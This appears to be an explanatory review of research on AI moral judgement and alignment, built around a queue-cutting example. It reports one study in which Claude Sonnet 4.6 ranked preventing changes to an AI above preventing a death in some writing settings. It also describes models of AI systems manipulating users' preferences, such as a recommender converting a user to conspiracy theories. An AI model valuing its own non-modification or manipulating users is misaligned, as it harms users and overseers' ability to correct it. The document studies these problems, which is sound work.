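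| What the agreement covers | People bargain | A system simulates the bargain | A system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | direct negotiation | virtual bargaining | precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | a public health body setting priorities | working out what weights a choice implies | stored weights |
| A rule | a legislature | universalization | stored rule |

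The cost falls from left to right, and so, usually, does the accuracy in unusual cases.

Suppose a person runs into a deli to buy water for an injured cyclist while five customers are waiting. Getting the water at once is worth 20 to the helper, and the delay makes each customer worse off by 1. The quickest way to decide is to follow a stored rule, and the obvious one is "don't cut in line", so the helper waits.

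For virtual bargaining, the system lists the people affected and the possible arrangements, then works out which one they would accept. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by the Nash product,

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x),

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with having no agreement. If everyone waits their turn when there is no agreement, then letting the helper through for free costs five people 1 each, and someone who bargains only for himself won't accept a loss. (The formula needs this condition stated separately. With four customers instead of five, the minus signs would cancel and the product would be positive.)

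They could still agree on a payment. The total gain from serving the helper first is 20 − 5 = 15, and the product is largest when the six of them share it equally. The helper therefore pays each customer the equivalent of 3.5, and everyone ends up 2.5 better off.

With virtual bargaining, the cyclist gets the water sooner, but most people would think it shabby to charge the helper for going first. The helper goes first for free if the customers care about the cyclist, or if they bargain over a rule for emergencies instead of this one case. Suppose each of the six faces such an emergency on one visit in a thousand. On average, each then gains 20/1,000 = 0.02 per visit from going first and loses 5/1,000 = 0.005 from letting the other five go first. Since everyone gains overall, they can all agree to the exception without a payment. Bargaining over a rule in this way is close to universalization.

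### When to think harder

A system also has to decide which approximation to use. In the researchers' formula, it picks the method m with the highest expected value of

Nash product of xₘ − C(m, xₘ),

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method arrives at, and C is the cost of computing, storing rules and asking people. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if it improves the expected result by more than it costs.

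The formula's result depends on the units used to measure utility. Doubling everyone's utility scale doesn't change the best bargain, but with six people it multiplies the Nash product by 64. The cost term stays the same, so the system would become far more likely to simulate a negotiation even though the case hadn't changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise the choice, and their experiment uses a simpler instruction, which tells the model to apply a rule if the case is ordinary or the stakes are low, and to simulate a bargain if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate.

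Under that approach, the rule settles the soda case and the bargain settles the injured cyclist's, which seems right. The rule also settles the dropped spoon case, because little is at stake, so a customer whom most people would let through has to wait. One wrong answer about a spoon does little harm, but a deli that gets the same request every week would do better to work out the answer once and store it as an exception. Levine and colleagues envisage systems updating their rules this way.

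The experiment used four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) and 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In the easy half, breaking the rule brings a small benefit and does serious harm. In the hard half, everyone gains and the harm is slight. All the prompts gave nearly perfect results on the easy stories. On the hard ones, the rule-following prompt used little text but was often wrong, while the virtual bargaining prompt was almost always right but used the most text. Letting the model choose between the two methods gave results in between on both accuracy and amount of text, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

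This shows that a prompt can make models spend more effort on some cases than on others. It is weaker evidence that the extra effort improves moral judgements. The researchers set the correct answers according to mutual benefit, and in the bargaining prompt they told the model to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other ideas about morality. The correct answer is also "break the rule" in every hard story and "keep it" in every easy one, with no borderline cases like the tap water. The researchers didn't test universalization.

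Some of the official answers are also disputable. In one story, an AI assistant can search an absent colleague's private email archive to save a project worth a $1.2 million bonus pool to the team. The official answer is that it should, because she would consent if asked. With no guidance on how to reason, DeepSeek R1 answered that it should not. Many people would prefer that answer, because the agent seeking access is also the one guessing whether she would consent.

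### The same choice in a news article and on Reddit

So far, the context has been part of the case, but the task a model is doing when it judges the case can also change its answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. Each choice came either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. These five settings can be compared in ten pairs.

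**The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between settings.** The models chose between 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. A statistical test checked whether the choices differed for each model, question and pair of settings. Of the 300 tests, 111 found a difference, when chance alone would produce about 15. The 37% is the share of tests that found a difference, not the share of choices that changed. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tried rewording the prompts, which produced significant differences in 10% of tests, and changing the amount of randomness in the answers, which did so in 5%, compared with 37% for changing the setting.

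In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers turned the choices into utilities and ranked the outcomes. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one of the ten pairs of settings. But each outcome had ten chances to change, and the typical move between two settings was only two or three places. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96.

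**Exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47.** The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities, so an outcome with twice the utility of another is worth two of it. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers calculated this ratio in all five settings and divided the largest by the smallest. The median, averaged over the models, was 2.47, so an outcome worth two of another in one setting might be worth about five in a different one. For exchanges between money and human life, the median factor was 1.89. Because the measure compares the two most extreme settings, sampling error alone would push it above 1. It also becomes unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero.

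Even modest shifts can change which of two outcomes ranks higher when the two are close. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video blog script, and in none in the other settings. A safety test that used only the question, without a setting, would have missed this.

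Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the answers change. A model's preferences may really differ between settings, or the model may be adjusting its answers to what it infers a teacher or a Reddit audience expects. Such adjustment would be unremarkable in a writing assistant, but still worrying if it also happened when the model had to act.

### Telling judgement from instability

A model that lets a diabetic cut the line but not someone who wants a soda is responding to context. So is a model that changes its verdict on the soda because the question was asked on Reddit. The size of the shift doesn't distinguish these cases, so evaluators have to specify which facts should matter and then vary those facts separately from the others.

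A researcher could put each of the 25 reasons from the line-cutting study into each of the five settings. Suppose a model lets the diabetic cut the line 95% of the time in every setting, but accepts the soda as a reason 10% of the time in a news article and 60% of the time in a Reddit post. One would hope the model treats the two reasons differently, but the change in its answers about the soda from one setting to the other needs an explanation.

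There may be a good reason for the gap between settings. Perhaps the model assumes the Reddit question is about a relaxed café where nobody minds if the rule is broken. The restaurant customer who switched to steak after hearing about the frog's legs similarly used the menu as evidence about the restaurant. To test this explanation, the researcher can state in every version that the line is long and people are in a hurry. If the gap disappears, the model was using the setting as evidence about the queue. Otherwise, the setting is affecting the verdict in some other way.

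We can recognize some inconsistencies as mistakes without a theory of which facts matter. A model that buys flour at $10.25 but not at $10.01 is making a mistake, whatever one thinks of the friend's limit. Likewise, if a traveller may skip the security line because his flight leaves in 40 minutes, a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes should also be allowed to skip it, all else equal.

Having the model act as well as write would also help. If it defends the soda drinker in a Reddit post but sends him to the back whenever it controls the queue, the setting has changed what it writes but not what it decides.

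Sauter and Schirmer compared how a model's judgments shift with context to how people's do. The comparison is useful evidence, but it can't settle which shifts are warranted. For example, people are more willing to break rules for their own family, but a robot serving a queue shouldn't favour its owner's relatives. Sauter and Schirmer can also make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activations, and a developer who does this has to know which shifts to keep.

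People's answers also vary. The traveller with three hours to spare got 19% approval in the line-cutting study and 5% in Jin and colleagues' data. A fair test would therefore ask people the same questions in the same five settings, and count a shift as instability only if neither the facts nor human variation can explain it.

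## Proposals to align AI with norms rather than preferences

Tests of moral judgement in language models usually take people's answers as the standard, and reward models learn from people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think both practices misuse preferences. They see a person's preferences as evidence about what she values, and think an AI system should follow norms that the people affected could agree on for the kind of work it does.

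### Four preferentist theses

They call the view they reject preferentist and divide it into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
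4. To be aligned with several people, it should do the same for their combined preferences.

These are related views rather than a single theory, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

They reject the first thesis partly because preferences can be incomplete. They also object that a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. For example, someone waiting in line may have promised to hold a place for a friend, who now wants to join her. She first evaluates her options by separate standards, such as loyalty and fairness, then weighs these against each other if she can, and finally decides. A system that stores only her decision can't predict what she would do if she hadn't made the promise, because it has no record that the promise mattered.

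Against the second thesis they object, like Rossi, that rational preferences needn't be morally acceptable.

The fourth thesis has a theorem behind it. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every person's preferences and the system's own meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

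The theorem assumes complete preferences. Choosing the weights also requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and utility theory alone doesn't provide a way to do that.

The choice of which preferences to sum also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most saying yes. Their answers would not establish whether the model should write the stories. Similarly, asking everyone at the deli whether they would enjoy being served first would not establish who should be served first.

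One proposal is that a system with a narrow task should follow the standards for that task, while a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Under this proposal, when other people are affected, the parties should negotiate the norms. Developers already use norms to some extent, since raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally want it. This makes the proposal more practical, but also means that part of it redescribes existing methods.

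### Helping someone cut in line

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it leaves hard choices to her. It respects the values behind her requests, which sometimes take priority over the requests. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

Suppose a customer at the deli wants another soda and asks the assistant on his phone to write a message that will get him to the front of the line. The assistant shouldn't invent a diabetic emergency, because that would deceive the cashier at the expense of everyone waiting. It could suggest that he ask the people ahead of him to let him go first. If he really is diabetic and needs sugar, it should help him explain this quickly.

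An AI system's role also affects how far it should take one person's side. A personal assistant may argue for one customer as strongly as it honestly can, whereas a robot that manages the queue should be impartial. A CP-net could represent this with a variable for the system's role, but someone would still have to work out what each role requires.

The ideal of respect for other people is less helpful when a customer wants a glass of tap water, a case that divided participants in the line-cutting study. It doesn't settle whether the customer may go straight to the cashier. A more specific norm could, but it isn't clear who should negotiate it. The people in line are affected, even though they don't use the assistant and may never have heard of it.

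Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the worry that people won't agree on norms. A system can follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, as in virtual bargaining. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, each party can use its own system. Where the effects are serious, people have a strong incentive to negotiate at least minimal standards. The second reply doesn't help in a queue, where serving one customer sooner delays others. If each customer's assistant argued only for its owner, the cashier would have to listen to many well-written arguments for going first.

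### When the system changes the person

A further objection to the third thesis is that people's preferences change, and an AI system may be what changes them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities,

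T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

describe how an action a changes both the world and the person. An action can therefore change how she will judge the next one.

In their example, a system can either show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob in his natural state, and the system acts ten times.

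One objective is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them. Showing him a conspiracy theory every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Another objective is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. Showing him ten conspiracy theories then scores −1,000, so the system leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and prevents him from returning to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

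Judging by later preferences has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

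An AI that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since converting him gains nothing in that time. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short planning horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

A much more cautious rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. This protects Bob, because his natural self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it also lets any possible future self veto a policy, so the assistant couldn't encourage Alice to eat well if some version of her would rather have been left alone. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, but often few other policies do. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

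Adding a record of past events to the state solved the earlier problem of treating two queues alike, but adding θ still leaves the designer to choose whose evaluation counts. The designer can't make that choice from the mathematics alone. The mathematics could be exactly the same if the example involved piano lessons, which a child hates at first and then loves, instead of conspiracy theories, yet many people would approve of that influence.

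Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't be the final standard here. Their ideal assistant lets a person's values change in acceptable ways and doesn't manipulate her. But this leaves a similar gap, because someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to make those limits more precise. They treat preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, all of which change through interaction with other people and with technology. Since an AI system will inevitably influence these layers, they think designers should control how it does so. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

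- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't create too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person doesn't regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** her preferences don't come to rest on more factual errors.
- **Empowerment:** when the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

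Suppose a robot's owner values fairness and dislikes it when the robot cuts in line to get her lunch. She rates the first two times at −5 each, then gets used to it and rates each later time at +3 because she gets her lunch sooner. If waiting is worth 0, cutting in line has a higher total rating than waiting over six or more trips.

Most of the constraints don't prevent this. She has no regrets, because she judges the result by her new preferences, and she hasn't acquired any false beliefs. Her preferences may even have become more coherent, since fairness no longer conflicts with her wish for a quick lunch. Empowerment might not apply either, because the robot could be quite sure what she wants.

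To bound the system's influence on preferences, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance Δ(t) between the preferences expected at time t under the system's policy and under the baseline. They require Δ(t) to stay below a limit δ at every step, and the sum of these distances to stay below a budget B. The first condition is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits only how far they are from the baseline at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump just short of δ.

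The budget also penalises lasting changes whether they are good or bad. If B is 20, a permanent shift of 0.5 uses it up in 40 steps, even if the owner has become more scrupulous. The method therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it could be a human tutor, and they acknowledge that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for someone heading towards addiction or violence. They leave the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance for others to specify.

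Keeping people close to their old preferences can also do harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Let V be a user's values, M the assistant's model of them, and E the values best suited to current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, their equations are

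M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))
V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)).

The assistant updates its model at rate λ, the user learns from her surroundings at rate w, and the assistant pulls her back towards its model of her with strength α. If E moves steadily by v at each step, the equations imply that she ends up trailing it by

v(1 + α/λ)/w.

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant trails by 0.1. With an assistant for which α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, she trails by 1.1, but the gap between her values and the assistant's model is only 0.2. In these simulations, people's trust in an assistant depends on that smaller gap, so she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

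The conditions in a queue might change because delis start taking phone orders and people walk past the line to collect them. An assistant with an outdated model could keep reinforcing its owner's belief that walking past the line is rude.

The simplified result shows why an assistant should update its model quickly, but part of the conclusion is built into the assumptions. The result assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best and that falling behind it is harmful. If pushing in became the norm, a person who still thought it wrong would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making ethical prescriptions, and that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

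### Thick models of value

Designers could also try to record people's values directly, most simply by writing them down, as in a constitution for a chatbot. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think plain text is too vague for this. In their example, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot instructed to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. The text doesn't specify which of these is most helpful.

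They propose thick models of value, which specify what kind of thing a value is, how values relate to each other and how they guide choices. For the dropped spoon, the three approaches might record the following:

| Approach | Example of what it records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | letting him through is better than making him wait | gives no reason, so it is unclear which other cases are similar |
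| Values as text | "Be fair to people in line" | leaves "fair" open to interpretation |
| Thick model | fairness, with what to look for (has he already queued, how long will others wait?) and why it matters | someone has to decide what counts as a value |

One existing method, moral graph elicitation, uses a language model to interview people. In one interview, participants consider how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive. Asking instead which advice they prefer would divide them, and asking for principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

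A thick model can also represent one value as an improvement on others. If honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should take priority. This would help a system apply its values to a new case, such as that of the injured cyclist's helper.

But knowing what to pay attention to doesn't determine how much each thing matters. Two people could both consider how long others will wait and whether the customer has already queued, but weigh these differently and so disagree about the tap water. The definition of a value can also exclude too much. One that Edelman and colleagues discuss excludes anything, such as acquiring wealth, that is merely a means to something else. Getting through a line quickly is also merely a means, so this definition would exclude most of what people in a queue want.

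Moral graph elicitation also depends on a language model to interpret what people say, so it still has some of the problems of plain text. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### Prohibitions instead of preferences

It may be easier to specify what an AI system must not do than what people prefer. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that which response is better depends on who is asking, why, and what they already know, so no finite set of rules or comparisons can capture people's preferences. But prohibitions, Cheng claims, are separate, checkable and stable across contexts. Each new one rules out more responses, until nearly all that remain are acceptable.

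Cheng's position paper cites several earlier results and reports no new experiments. In one of those results, a language model trained only by penalising wrong answers did as well on mathematics benchmarks as models trained with standard reinforcement learning. Cheng also blames preference data for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, because raters sometimes prefer an agreeable response to a correct one.

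The mathematics result is weak evidence about moral rules, because an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whoever asks, and it is doubtful whether the same is true of cutting in line. Another method Cheng cites learns from responses labelled both desirable and undesirable, so it doesn't show that prohibitions are enough.

The evidence about queues contradicts the claim of stability. "Don't cut in line" is a prohibition, but majorities in the line-cutting study accepted many reasons for breaking it. Cheng includes revealing private information among prohibited behaviours, but Karli wanted her husband to know her prescriptions. Even a ban on offensive words depends on context. Edelman and colleagues mention AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

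Prohibitions can also conflict, although Cheng says that they don't. A robot that must neither cut in line nor leave anyone in danger can't obey both rules if it has to cut in line to get sugar to a diabetic in time. Adding an exception would permit an action the robot had ruled out, so the set of permitted actions can grow as well as shrink. A designer could write "don't cut in line without a good reason", which holds in every context, but checking it takes all the judgement the prohibition was meant to avoid.

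Cheng's narrower recommendation is more convincing. It uses prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and leaves qualities such as helpfulness and tone to preference learning. A rule against inventing a medical emergency, for instance, would probably hold in almost any queue. But designers would still have to test each prohibition for exceptions.

### The case for keeping preferences

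Despite these criticisms, most of the research still uses preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It found that 79% didn't define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

Those figures probably overstate how dominant preferences are in the wider field, because Smart and colleagues selected from papers that cite at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. They report that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but pairs of reviewers agreed on that question only 51% of the time. They report overall agreement of around 85%, but the published rates for the fifteen questions average about 70%.

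The critics are also not all independent, because Matija Franklin co-authored the papers by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Edelman and colleagues, and Tomašev and colleagues.

One good reason to keep using preferences is that researchers can measure them. For example, anyone can check whether a model predicts the verdicts in the line-cutting study. It is harder to test whether a system has correctly identified what fairness means to someone. If the system treats her choices as not reflecting her real values, she needs some way to show that it is wrong.

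Aligning AI with preferences also gives weight to people's own judgement. If Alice orders fast food, her assistant could decide that she really values health and the order is only a passing urge. It might be right, since she had asked it to refuse such requests. But she may have changed her mind, and an assistant that always trusts its theory of her values over her latest request would be hard to overrule. Edelman and colleagues reply that choices alone don't distinguish what someone values from an addiction or the effects of social pressure. Asking her which of her wants she endorses would help, though they point out that deciding when her answer is reliable requires another judgement about values.

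Many of the objections are to a single, fixed utility function rather than to preferences in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend CP-nets, temporal logic and reward machines as better ways to represent preferences. They also accept ordinary reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Their ideal assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers.

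Negotiating norms requires this information too. Suppose most customers at a deli are regulars, and they want the robot to serve regulars before strangers. Adding up everyone's preferences could favour that rule, but requiring that strangers also be able to accept it would probably exclude it. To know that the strangers would object, and whether anything would change their minds, the negotiators have to ask them what they want or make a good guess.
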